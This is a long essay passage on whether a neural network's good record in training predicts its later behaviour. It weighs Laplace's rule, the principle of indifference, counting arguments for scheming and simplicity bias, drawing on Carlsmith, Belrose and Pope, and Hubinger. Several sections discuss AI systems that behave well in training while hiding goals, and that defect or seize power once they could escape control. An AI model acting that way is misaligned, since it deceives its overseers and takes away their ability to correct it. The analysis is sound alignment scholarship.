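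This ambiguity matters in practice for neural networks. Suppose a shop trains a chatbot only on refund requests that its policy allows. The chatbot learns to approve them, and the customers are happy. Then someone asks for a refund that the policy forbids. The chatbot's behaviour in training is consistent with three different responses, depending on what "the same as in training" means. If it means the same outputs, the chatbot will approve the refund. If it means the same rule, and the rule was to apply the policy, the chatbot will refuse. If it means the same goal, and the goal was to please customers, the chatbot may refuse the refund but invent a discount to make up for it.

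A sceptic can fairly reply that nobody expects emeralds to turn blue. An AI that is friendly until some moment and murderous afterwards seems just as contrived, and can be dismissed along with the poisoned cookies. This is a good reply to arbitrary switches, but some switches have a reason behind them. One reader's comment on Carlsmith's essay describes an AI that wants only to maximise its reward. It would be unsurprising if this AI worked well while it could not escape human control and stopped once it could, even though its goal contains no date and never changes. Similarly, an employee who is polite only to keep a salary may become rude after winning the lottery, without any change of character.

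It is also unclear which descriptions come naturally to a network. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), Goodman thought that people prefer "green" to "grue" only because "green" is entrenched in their practices. The paper also gives an evolutionary explanation: noticing green things was useful to human ancestors. Neural networks have no such ancestry, and they respond to some image features that people cannot understand. Carlsmith is more hopeful about language models. They begin by learning from a vast amount of human writing, so he thinks they have to grasp concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives.

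If a network learns a slightly different concept from the one intended, the result need not be a disaster. Carlsmith imagines an AI guided by "schmonesty", which coincides with honesty throughout training but departs from it in some other cases. Two people can similarly disagree about what honesty requires in a bizarre hypothetical case while both remain trustworthy at work. The risk depends on whether schmonesty departs dangerously from honesty in situations the AI will actually meet. This suggests a weaker and more defensible version of the default, in which a network's behaviour stays close enough to what people wanted in the cases that come up. Carlsmith grants that the strangeness of the concept makes this harder to be sure of.

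### What a clean record is worth

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that turns a record of past cases into a probability for the next one. Suppose that every case has the same unknown probability p of failure and that, before any evidence comes in, all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Laplace's rule of succession then gives

probability that the next case fails = (failures + 1)/(cases + 2)

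For a clean record of n cases, one obtains this by averaging p over all its possible values, giving each value a weight of (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability that it would have produced n successes in a row:

∫p(1 − p)ⁿdp ÷ ∫(1 − p)ⁿdp = [1/((n + 1)(n + 2))] ÷ [1/(n + 1)] = 1/(n + 2)

After a million safe conversations, the rule gives a probability of 1/1,000,002, or about one in a million, that the next one will go wrong. But suppose those conversations contained only ten kinds of situation that were new to the network, and it behaved well in all ten. The probability that it will misbehave in an eleventh is then 1/12, or about 8%. If it had misbehaved in three of the ten, the probability would be 4/12, or one in three. If no past case is comparable to the next one, the number of cases is zero and the rule gives 1/2, which comes entirely from the starting assumption.

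The same record without failures thus gives an estimated chance of failure of one in a million or one in twelve, depending on what is counted as a case. Laplace's rule provides no way to choose between these estimates, because it assumes that all the cases are comparable.

Even on the more favourable count, the network may still fail if people use it heavily enough. After n clean cases, the probability that the next m will also be clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). If n and m are both a million, that is about one half. A roughly even chance of at least one failure would hardly matter if the failure were a rude reply, but would matter a great deal if it were irreversible.

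Barnett and colleagues mention situations that never appeared in the training data, which could be counted by conversation or by kind. Nearly every conversation contains some wording that is new to the network, but one more request for a cake recipe is still a new example from a familiar distribution, so it adds to the million conversations and not to the ten kinds. Carlsmith notes that it is hard to say what counts as "in distribution", but argues that public use generally goes beyond training because developers cannot capture all the variety of the real world in advance. That seems right, and it means the record includes some new kinds of situation, though there is no agreed way of counting them.

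Changes to the software around a model can also make old cases less comparable to new ones. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) describes a test in which the same surrounding software raised one model's score on one measure to the top of the scale and left another model's unchanged. The paper recommends that evaluators report the exact configuration they tested and state which claims about real use the results support. On that view, a chatbot's good record would not automatically transfer to an agent that runs on the same model with different tools.

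For the dispute over AI risk, the most important distinction is between situations in which an AI could successfully seize power or escape control and those in which it could not. Nearly all of the millions of daily conversations are of the second kind. Sceptics who treat the two kinds alike must assume that the difference has little effect on what the network does. Carlsmith lists reasons to doubt this, including that an AI has more incentive to seek power when it is more likely to succeed, and that a wider choice of actions may reveal that its refusals were shallow. More conversations of the second kind cannot settle whether the sceptics' assumption is correct.

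### Evidence from one set of conditions

In the blog post *Don't Worry*, existential risk researcher Anders Sandberg describes how scientists once extended a sound result too far. In 1940, an article in Scientific American reassured readers who feared that uranium experiments might blow up New York. French physicists had started a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium under water, but it died out because the neutrons it released moved too fast to split many more atoms. The physicists cautioned that this might be true only under their experimental conditions. According to the article, most scientists thought it very likely true in general.

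Two years later, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a pile of uranium and graphite, a material that slows neutrons, and this time the reaction kept itself going. The pile contained 45,000 blocks of graphite, according to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the online resources for Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

Sandberg concludes that evidence from known conditions extends to others only if nobody can change the conditions or if the result follows a smooth trend. Neither was true of uranium, and AI developers change the conditions on purpose whenever they build a larger model or give it more freedom to act. An argument for safety could instead rest on something that AI can never do, but that limitation has to be relevant to the danger. AI systems that always made factual mistakes, for example, could still be dangerous, as people who make mistakes can be.

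A system's behaviour can change abruptly even when the underlying change is gradual. Suppose that in a nuclear chain reaction, each atom that splits causes k others to split, on average. If 1,000 atoms split at the start and k is 0.9, about 5 will split in the fiftieth generation. If k is 1.1, about 117,000 will. A steady increase in k makes little visible difference until k passes 1, after which the reaction grows instead of dying out.

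Sceptics reply that AI is changing gradually enough for people to notice trouble and correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that engineers must make AI safe before it becomes powerful enough to kill everyone, and that their methods must then work on the first try. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line between the time before AI has that power and the time after. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but cannot take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage. They also say that OpenAI's models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, observed problems and fixed those problems in later versions.

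The Chicago experiment gives this reply some support. Fermi's team measured neutron activity as the pile grew and used the readings to predict when the reaction would sustain itself. But they knew from theory which quantity to watch and what its critical value was. Developers have no such theory for neural networks, so they have to rely mainly on the behaviour they see. That will work if dangerous tendencies first show up in mild forms and correcting the mild forms also removes the serious ones.

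Relying on a clean record would not work against scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to gain power for other ends later, because a scheming AI could produce a clean record at every stage. Carlsmith is very worried about scheming but sets it aside when comparing AI systems with image classifiers, since nobody suspects a classifier of faking its results.

If an AI isn't scheming, Carlsmith thinks developers might be able to keep each step small. They could increase its abilities only while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then test it thoroughly at that level before trusting it with more. They could also keep training it on a random sample of its real tasks, so that dangerous situations need not look different from those in training. If this worked, more of the situations that matter would be comparable with past ones. But a plan for making the default reliable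 is not evidence that it already is.

Expecting a network to behave as it did in training is a sound way to predict how a slightly improved chatbot will behave when it does similar work with similar tools. Anyone who forecasts a sudden turn to malice in such a case needs a specific reason. Past behaviour is much weaker evidence about an AI that could take control and keep it, because few if any past cases are comparable and nobody has shown that the trend extends so far. Carlsmith defends much of the sceptics' reasoning but still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AI with strange motives to turn down a chance to take control. But the lack of strong evidence from past behaviour does not make catastrophe likely, and any estimate of its likelihood has to rest on other grounds.

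## Spreading probability evenly over what a network might do

When no past case resembles the next one, a forecaster can still list the possible outcomes and give each the same probability. John Maynard Keynes named this the principle of indifference in 1921. Laplace's rule similarly gives a network with no comparable record a 1/2 chance of failure.

If n alternatives exclude one another and cover every possibility, and nothing known favours any of them, each gets a probability of 1/n. If k of them have some property, then

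probability of the property = k/n

In a counting argument about AI, n might be the number of goals compatible with good behaviour in training, and k the number of those that are bad. If k is close to n, a bad goal is almost certain.

Equal probabilities are right for dice because people make and roll them in ways that give every face an equal chance, as the philosopher John Norton points out in *Problems for Probability*. That is a positive reason for equal probabilities, whereas the principle of indifference requires only that there be no reason for unequal ones. Norton illustrates the difference with two coins on display. Someone who knows nothing else about them might give a probability of 1/3 each to no heads, one head and two heads. Someone used to tossing coins would count four arrangements, two of which show one head, and give one head a probability of 1/2. The right answer depends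 on how the coins got there, and if a collector laid them out to show both sides, the probability of one head is 1.

### How the list changes the answer

Suppose a network is about to enter a situation unlike any in its training, and nobody has any idea what it will do. Spreading probability evenly over "harmful" and "not harmful" gives harm a probability of 1/2. If the alternatives are instead "behaves as trained", "breaks down" and "does harm competently", competent harm has a probability of 1/3. If they are the intended goal and 99 others, the probability that the network will pursue an unintended goal is 99/100.

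The last figure is not a probability of harm, because some of the 99 goals may be harmless. Carlsmith's schmonesty would be one of the 99 even if it never led a network to hurt anyone. To estimate the probability of catastrophe, one has to say how many of the 99 are dangerous, and the principle does not help with that. A sceptic can also use the same method by splitting "behaves as trained" into 98 kinds of helpfulness. Together with "breaks down" and "does harm competently", that makes 100 alternatives, and the probability of competent harm falls to 1/100.

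Using several lists at once leads to contradictions. Keynes imagined a book that nobody has seen. Its cover is either red or not red, so the principle gives red a probability of 1/2. The same reasoning gives black and blue 1/2 each. The three add up to 3/2, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 1.

One remedy is to use only the most finely divided list, such as the four arrangements of the two coins, but Norton objects that many subjects have no finest division. Colours, for example, form a continuous spectrum, and one can always divide a band of it further. One could instead spread probability evenly along the spectrum, but an even spread over wavelengths is uneven over frequencies, and there is no basis for choosing wavelengths over frequencies or the reverse.

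The same difficulty arises with a network's reliability. Suppose engineers know only that a network fails between once in 10 uses and once in 1,000. They can describe this as a failure rate between 0.001 and 0.1, or as an average of 10 to 1,000 uses per failure. How likely is the network to fail more often than once in 100 uses?

Spreading evenly over failure rates: (0.1 − 0.01)/(0.1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.91

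Spreading evenly over uses per failure: (100 − 10)/(1,000 − 10) ≈ 0.09

The engineers have the same information in both cases. Laplace's rule spreads probability over failure rates, so even its modest-looking answers depend on this kind of choice.

### A chord drawn at random

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand devised the best-known example. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. A chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is drawn at random. Bertrand asked how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

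If the circle has radius 1, a chord at distance d from the centre has length 2√(1 − d²). The sides of the triangle are 1/2 from the centre, so the chord is longer than a side whenever d is less than 1/2.

One way to draw the chord is to pick its two ends at random on the circle. We can turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first end. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if its second end falls on the arc opposite that corner, which has a probability of 1/3.

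One could instead pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius. Then d is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the probability is 1/2.

Or one could pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole area of the circle. The midpoint has to fall inside a smaller circle of radius 1/2, which has an area of π/4 out of π, so the probability is 1/4.

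Bertrand concluded that none of the answers is right or wrong, because the question is badly posed. Drawing a chord "at random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to draw it. Training is the corresponding procedure for neural networks, and someone who understood how it selects a network would not need the principle of indifference.

Sometimes no description of the possibilities is more natural than the others. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, illustrates this with an older puzzle about a glass of wine and water in which the ratio of water to wine is somewhere between 1/2 and 2. Spreading probability evenly over that ratio gives a 1/3 chance that the glass holds more wine than water. Spreading it evenly over the ratio of wine to water, which also lies between 1/2 and 2, gives a 2/3 chance. Swapping the words "wine" and "water" turns either description into the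 other, so there is no reason to prefer one.

### The argument that networks always overfit

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) attack a counting argument for scheming from an earlier report by Carlsmith. According to this argument, a network that does well in training without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, whereas a scheming network can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training helps achieve nearly all of them. In this sense there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, so other things being equal, one should expect training to produce a schemer.

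Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new examples. A network that overfits, meaning that it fits its training examples but fails on new ones, can do almost anything with the new ones. More possible networks therefore overfit than do well on new examples, so we should expect training to produce one that overfits. Researchers found this kind of reasoning persuasive before the rise of deep learning, when they commonly assumed that a model with more adjustable numbers than training examples would overfit.

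Belrose and Pope test the parody on an experiment from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), in which networks learned to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions from problems to sums is 19,999 to the power of 100 million, which has about 430 million digits. Fixing the answers to 992 training problems barely shortens that number. A function picked evenly from those that get all 992 right would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of solving any other problem, so it would solve about 5,000 of the remaining 100 million. Yet a network trained on 992 problems did generalise to new ones.

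Caballero and colleagues studied how performance changes as networks get more data, computing power or weights. Their training sets for addition ranged from 144 to 1,008 problems, and performance on arithmetic improved late and abruptly. Counting the functions that fit the training problems cannot explain that improvement either, because nearly all of them are useless on the remaining problems, whether the network sees 144 or 1,008.

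Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalise badly. As Belrose and Pope describe the method, the experimenters added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for doing badly on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but got less than 53% of test examples right, where guessing would get 50%. Networks trained in the ordinary way fitted the training data perfectly and got 98.5% of test examples right. The bad networks usually had weights similar to those of the good ones, but ordinary training still did not produce them.

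The geometry of the weights may be part of the reason. Each setting of the weights is a point in a space with one dimension for every weight. Some solutions lie in wide regions, where changing the weights a little hardly affects the training loss, and others lie in narrow ones. According to the volume hypothesis, which *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) discusses, gradient descent tends to find regions with large volumes. When there are many dimensions, small differences in width produce large differences in volume. A region twice as wide as another in each of 20 dimensions has about a million times the volume. If narrow regions with bad solutions outnumbered such wide regions with good ones by a thousand to one, the good ones would still fill 99.9% of the total volume. However, width cannot be the whole explanation, because researchers have also found narrow solutions that generalise well.

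The parody shows that a large count is not enough to predict what training will produce, but it does not show that networks will not scheme. People who fear scheming already expect AI to be good at its work, and a scheming network would also get the new addition problems right. Those problems were of the same kind as the old ones, and the CoinRun agent likewise did well on new levels when the coin was in its usual place.

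In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, one reader points out that counting works for a lottery only because every ticket has the same chance. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, nearly all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but one can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. Another reader defends counting arguments, but only for networks that are capable of scheming and understand their situation. Nearly every goal can lead such a network to behave well in training. For other networks, the reader agrees that counting scheming goals provides negligible evidence for catastrophe.

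### Carlsmith's restaurants

Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a network to end up scheming, so he thinks scheming deserves substantial probability unless somebody can explain why training would avoid them. He admits this is not especially principled. Belrose and Pope reply that an equally loose argument would have given substantial probability to overfitting.

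Carlsmith accepts that it would have, but does not think that was a mistake before the evidence came in. He imagines that a man called Bob lives in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. All anyone knows is that Bob ate at a restaurant on Saturday. Strict counting gives a Chinese restaurant a probability of 1,000/1,101, or 91%, and Carlsmith agrees that the probability should be high. It then emerges that Bob played golf in some of his free time the week before. The city has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, so counting would have made a cinema the most likely choice. Carlsmith doubts that this failure should much change anyone's belief that Bob ate at a Chinese restaurant.

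In the same way, he argues, the discovery that networks do not overfit is evidence against scheming only if whatever prevents overfitting also prevents training from producing schemers. Nobody has convinced him that they know what prevents overfitting. Even if training favoured networks that behave alike during training and afterwards, that would not be enough to rule out schemers, since a schemer pursues the same goal in both.

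To estimate how much Bob's golf should matter, suppose it is equally likely that he chooses places in proportion to their numbers and that he ignores the numbers, giving each of the three kinds a 1/3 chance. A Chinese meal then starts with a probability of 62%. Golf had a 9% chance if Bob follows the numbers and a 33% chance if he ignores them, so learning about it cuts the probability that he follows them from 50% to 21%. The probability of a Chinese meal falls by about a quarter, to 46%. A Chinese meal is still the best single guess, as Carlsmith would expect, but several more failures like this one would make the numbers almost irrelevant.

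The example is also persuasive largely because of what people know about restaurants. A city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants because many people there like Chinese food, and Bob is probably similar to them. The number of goals someone can think of is not similar evidence about training. A closer comparison would be a list of every dish a cook could conceivably make, including those nobody would order.

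Carlsmith also thinks his critics should explain how they would reason from ignorance instead. If one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer, it seems reasonable to give a resident named Mortimer Snodgrass a probability of about 1/1,000, even though nobody designed the town to work like a die. This is a problem for anyone who rejects equal probabilities altogether. But people are natural units to count when looking for a murderer, and listing Snodgrass under three nicknames would not make him three times as likely to be the murderer. Nobody knows how to count goals in the same way, because nobody knows how to tell a thousand different goals from a thousand variants of one.

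### Deciding what to count

Belrose and Pope describe the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal to apply the principle of indifference only to the more fundamental of two variables, meaning the one that explains the other. This could save the counting argument for scheming without also saving the parody. Under his proposal, if a network has a separate component that stores its goal, and this goal explains its behaviour, we should spread probability evenly over goals rather than over functions from inputs to outputs.

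Belrose and Pope reject Huemer's rule, but they also argue that goals would fail his test. They think a network learns many habits that particular contexts trigger, and that talk of goals summarises the resulting behaviour. They add that even a system with an explicit internal objective might not act as though it wanted to achieve it. They imagine hospital software in which a language model suggests plans for an operation and a classifier picks the plan that looks least likely to end in a malpractice suit. They argue that, given more and more plans to choose from, the software would find ones that exploit the classifier's mistakes rather than start blackmailing administrators to cancel surgery. It might, for example, pick a plan in which staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate.

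Carlsmith answers that goals really explain much of human behaviour. For example, someone might buy a flight to New York because they want to go there. If an AI plans as people do, its goals will explain its actions in the same sense.

But Huemer's rule seems to apply to something more fundamental than goals, because a network's training explains any goals it has. Developers can inspect the ingredients of training, and they choose the distribution from which they draw the random starting weights. Little at the most fundamental level is therefore unknown in a way that calls for spreading probability evenly. Nobody can work out which goals will result from training, and giving every goal the same probability is just a guess at the answer.

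In an online exchange in May 2026, a critic compared counting arguments to flat maps. A Mercator map makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa, and the critic argued that the apparent share of dangerous outcomes likewise depends on how one reduces complicated minds to a simple list of goals. A defender replied that the choice of list hardly matters, because friendly goals make up little of almost any list unless someone deliberately builds in a great deal of specific information. The critic objected that this reply was itself a counting argument, applied to the possible lists.

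The defender then proposed counting all the possible settings of the weights in an enormous network. Computers store weights with limited precision, so the possible settings are finite in number and do have a finest division. The defender thought that some settings would produce a superintelligent AI, but that only a tiny fraction of those AIs would be friendly. The critic replied that, of all the possible sets of DNA that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, yet intelligent animals often have legs because natural selection favoured them.

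This is a good reason not to infer the result of a selection process from the share of possibilities that existed before it began. But it offers only limited reassurance about AI, because legs helped animals in the places where selection was operating, while developers can select for friendliness only in the situations they include in training or testing. The two sides ended up closer than they began. The critic accepted that counting arguments provide some evidence, though less the further they are from how developers actually train AI. The defender agreed that almost all the work lies in finding out how training changes the starting odds. The starting count is of very little use if training can change the odds as much as it did in the defender's example, where the chance of a friendly AI rose from one in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ to about 50% after two stages of training. The defender admitted to making up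 these figures on the spot.

### Declining to name one probability

All of this assumes that someone who knows nothing should still have a probability. Norton denies it. Take two outcomes, A and B, that exclude each other and do not cover every possibility. Someone completely ignorant about them, he argues, has no more reason to expect "A or B" than to expect A alone, so A, B and "A or B" should all get the same value, I. If I were a probability, the value of "A or B" would have to be the sum of the other two:

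I = I + I, so I = 0

But someone who is completely ignorant about A is equally ignorant about not-A. The probabilities of A and not-A must add up to 1:

I + I = 1, so I = 1/2

No number satisfies both equations, and Norton concludes that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. On this view, "the network has the intended goal", "it has one of the 99 others" and "it has the 37th goal on the list" all get the same value. Giving the intended goal a probability of 1/100, by contrast, makes a lack of evidence for it look like evidence against it. Weatherson (2005) writes in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?* that reaching a position where one can treat something as a known risk is "a cognitive achievement", but the principle of indifference makes it seem easy.

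Norton acknowledges, as a drawback of his proposal, that the value I is hard to update by the usual method of revising probabilities as evidence arrives. It therefore describes only people who know nothing relevant, which excludes everyone in the dispute over AI risk.

A less drastic alternative is to use a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee in which each member has a definite opinion. If a coin has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses, every member gives heads a probability of about 1/2. If nobody has tossed the coin and it might have any bias, the members' opinions range from 0 to 1. The principle of indifference gives 1/2 in both cases, which hides this difference.

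Suppose that the evidence about a network rules out only probabilities of harm below 0.001 and above 0.5. The lower end is roughly the highest probability that Belrose and Pope would give to scheming. This range supports neither a sceptic who says that harm is very unlikely, since it includes 0.5, nor someone who says that harm is likely, since it includes 0.001. Taking the midpoint, about 0.25, would just apply the principle of indifference to the probabilities themselves. The range does contradict anyone who calls harm impossible or nearly certain, so its ends need evidence just as a single number would.

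New evidence can move the range. Suppose every safe network passes a test but only one harmful network in ten does. If the network passes, each member of the committee divides the odds of harm by ten, and the range becomes roughly 0.0001 to 0.09. A range from 0 to 1 would not move at all, because for any probability after the test, some member started with an opinion that leads to it. Philosophers call this belief inertia, and the usual way to avoid it is to leave out the most extreme opinions from the start, which takes some knowledge.

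### What bets reveal

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, objects that people have to act, and that a range cannot tell them how. He understands why ranges are attractive. If a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, no exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems right. But suppose that someone's range for rain tomorrow runs from 10% to 80%, and Elga offers them two bets in quick succession. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. If the probability of rain is p, then

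expected gain from bet A = 15 − 25p

expected gain from bet B = 25p − 10

Bet A is worth taking when p is below 0.6, and bet B when p is above 0.4, so anyone with a single probability will take at least one of them. Someone with the wide range has committee members for and against each bet, and so seems free to refuse A, then refuse B, and give up a guaranteed $5. Elga considers this irrational. The person could avoid it by always using the midpoint, 45%, but they would then have to value a ticket that pays $100 for rain at exactly $45, and might as well have started with a single probability.

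Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga assumes too much about what rationality requires, and that people with imprecise probabilities can choose reasonably. Other philosophers pointed out that at least one rule for deciding with ranges of probabilities forbids refusing both bets. Elga has acknowledged this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though Bradley and Steele think the rule gives odd results in other cases. Philosophers still disagree about which rule is best.

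The defender of counting arguments raised a simpler version of the objection in the exchange of May 2026. The defender imagined someone in a separate world, unaffected by ours, who is offered a bet on superintelligent AI. The bet pays a billion dollars if the AI does not kill everyone and costs one cent if it does. Refusing would be absurd, and the defender inferred that anyone who accepts must have a probability in mind. But accepting shows only that the person considers survival more likely than about one in 100 billion, and every member of the committee with the range from 0.001 to 0.5 would agree with that. Identifying a single probability would require finding the exact price at which the person switches from refusing the bet to accepting it. Someone with a range may instead have a band of prices at which they would neither buy the bet nor sell it.

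Decisions about AI work in much the same way. Suppose a company would gain 1 unit from releasing a safe model and lose 100 from releasing a harmful one. If it cares only about expected gain, it should release the model when the probability of harm is below 1/101, or about 1%. If the committee's probabilities of harm range from 0.001 to 0.5, its members disagree about whether to release the model, but the company still has to release it or hold it back. Its choice would not reveal a hidden estimate of the danger or be evidence of what the network will do.

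## Weighting possible behaviours by simplicity

Anyone who sees ten dots in a straight line will expect an eleventh to fall on the same line, though countless curves pass through the first ten. If training has a similar preference for simple functions, known as simplicity bias, forecasters have a reason to assign some behaviours more probability than others. Such a preference could explain why networks don't overfit, but it is harder to say whether it makes dangerous behaviour less likely.

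### Counting programs instead of functions

In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that the parody about overfitting relies on counting functions. He thinks one should count programs, many of which can compute the same function. His example is a set of points that lie along a line. A huge number of programs compute the line, since one can take the shortest and add comments or other material that does nothing. If one counts functions instead, there seems to be only one way to learn the line and endless ways to memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere.

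Suppose that every program is 20 bits long. If a function needs only k of them, the other bits can take any value without changing what the program does, so

number of programs for the function = 2²⁰⁻ᵏ

A line that needs 8 bits leaves 12 free, so 4,096 programs produce it. A function that memorises the points and needs 18 bits has only 4 programs, so 100 such functions have 400 in total. Someone who counts functions will give the line a probability of 1/101, or about 1%, while someone who counts programs will give it 4,096/4,496, or 91%.

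The memorising functions would together outweigh the line if there were more than 1,024 of them at this length, but their number is limited because it takes bits to make them differ. If a table of the training points takes 11 bits, only 9 remain, so at most 2⁹ = 512 programs can contain the table. Another training point that takes 3 bits to store lowers that maximum to 64. If the new point lies on the line, the line still has all its 4,096 programs, so more data makes generalisation more likely.

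Belrose and Pope's second parody is that simplicity should favour overfitting too, because a network that overfits could give the same answer to everything outside its training data, and nothing is simpler than that. The parody leaves out the bits needed to store the table. Even if the constant answer takes only 1 bit, the whole program takes 12 and has 256 versions, far fewer than the line has.

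Hubinger's fix still spreads probability evenly, but over programs. This is equivalent to choosing each bit of a program by tossing a coin, so a program has a 1 in 256 chance of starting with any particular 8 bits. The Solomonoff prior extends this idea to programs of any length, and each extra bit a program needs halves its probability.

### When the simpler rule is the wrong one

Suppose two rules fit all the training data. The intended rule needs 10 bits and is implemented by 1,024 programs, while an unintended proxy needs 8 bits and is implemented by 4,096. Counting programs gives the proxy a probability of 80%. Nobody has measured the lengths of the two rules in CoinRun, but "go right" could well be shorter than "get the coin", because an agent can follow it without recognising coins.

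The same arithmetic suggests why moving the coin in a few training levels helped so much. "Go right" no longer fits the data, but "go right, except in these three levels" does. If each exception takes 4 bits, this patched rule needs 20 bits and only one program implements it, compared with 1,024 for the intended rule. A reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay similarly argued that the strange rules that would also fit the scattered coins seem more complicated than going after the coin.

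Designers therefore need data that exclude every rule shorter than the one they want. In the toy example, they could check every shorter program, because there are only 1,022 programs between 1 and 9 bits long. If the intended rule needed 1,000 bits, there would be more than 10³⁰⁰ shorter programs. Most would not fit the data, but nobody could check them all.

Real networks are sometimes biased towards simple features. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes research in which networks could classify examples by either of two features. One feature separated the classes with a single straight cut, while the other needed more than one. The networks relied on the first feature even when it left a smaller gap between the classes. The paper adds that simplicity bias can harm generalisation on harder or noisier tasks.

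### Evidence from random and trained networks

A network has something like free bits, because many settings of its weights compute the same function. Weights that don't affect the output can take any value, so a function that uses few weights should come up more often when the weights are chosen at random.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) recounts a 2019 study by Valle-Pérez and colleagues of how likely a network with random weights is to compute each possible function. With seven yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, for example, there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Some functions were many orders of magnitude more likely than others, and the more likely ones were generally simpler. One measure used was Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when a function's outputs contain repeated patterns, much as a repetitive document makes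 a small zip file.

Mingard and colleagues argued in 2021 that gradient descent behaves much like a random draw from the networks that fit the data. If so, most of the bias towards simple functions exists before training starts. Pakman and colleagues point out that this argument needs strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide networks. In 2025, Mingard and colleagues found that a function's probability falls roughly exponentially as its complexity rises. They also pushed networks into a "chaotic" regime, which weakened the bias and made generalisation worse. This experiment is better evidence than a correlation that the bias helps networks generalise.

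Experiments on whether random networks generalise as well as trained ones had given conflicting results. Peleg and Hein drew weights at random until a network fitted its training data, and the resulting networks did worse than trained ones. This method was practical only for up to 32 examples. Yang and colleagues used far more data and found that typical networks that fitted it often did as well as carefully trained ones, or better.

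Pakman and colleagues tested networks of intermediate size, with between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, that classified small pictures of digits or clothes. No computer could try every setting of the weights, so they used a random walk that increasingly avoids the combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. They estimated how many settings produce each combination from how strongly the walk had to avoid it to even out the visits. As the training set grew from 30 to 300 and then 600 pictures, the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank.

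In a memo inspired by a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner agrees that the counting argument for scheming fails. He considers the Solomonoff prior irrelevant to gradient descent and an even weaker basis for prediction than counting functions, which are at least related to neural networks. He thinks that rescuing the argument for scheming would require an estimate of what share of possible weight settings leads to scheming. Hubinger would be happy to count weight settings but agrees that nobody understands them well enough to do it effectively.

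The experiments answer part of Turner's objection, since they found a bias towards simplicity in actual networks. Turner himself mentions evidence that the share of weight settings that compute a function is a good guide to how often training finds it. But Pakman and colleagues needed 10,000 labelled test pictures to sort their networks, and nobody has a comparable test for sorting networks into schemers and non-schemers.

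### What makes a function simple

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Suppose a second language has a built-in instruction for coins, so that "get the coin" needs only 6 bits while "go right" still needs 8. The intended rule now has 16,384 programs, compared with 4,096 for "go right", and its probability rises from 20% to 80%. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) acknowledges that, on finite data, one could choose a language to fit any measure of simplicity. Goodman's "grue" raised the same difficulty.

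The usual reply is that a program can translate one programming language into another, so changing languages adds at most a fixed number of bits to the length of a rule's description. Carlsmith isn't sure when that number is small enough to ignore, but it clearly matters when the descriptions of two rules differ by 2 bits.

In *counting arguments in ai safety*, the May 2026 exchange about maps, the defender of counting proposed drawing an AI's goal at random, giving more probability to goals that have shorter descriptions. The defender would bet 999,999 to 1 that the goal drawn would not be building catgirls. The critic accepted the general idea but doubted that there is a single right way to encode goals.

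Carlsmith suggests avoiding the choice of language by asking how many weights a network uses for an algorithm. He finds it plausible that training favours algorithms that use fewer weights, because this leaves more weights for other tasks. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm* offers a related measure, the overall size of the weights, and argues that the common practice of keeping weights small already strongly favours short programs. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) lists several other measures, including how straight the boundary between categories is, and proposes one based on frequency. It also suggests that simplicity bias affects different kinds of image task differently. Simon and colleagues still list the choice of measure as an open problem in the field.

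There is also a risk of arguing in a circle. A result called the Levin bound limits the probability p(f) that random weights will produce a function f:

p(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c)

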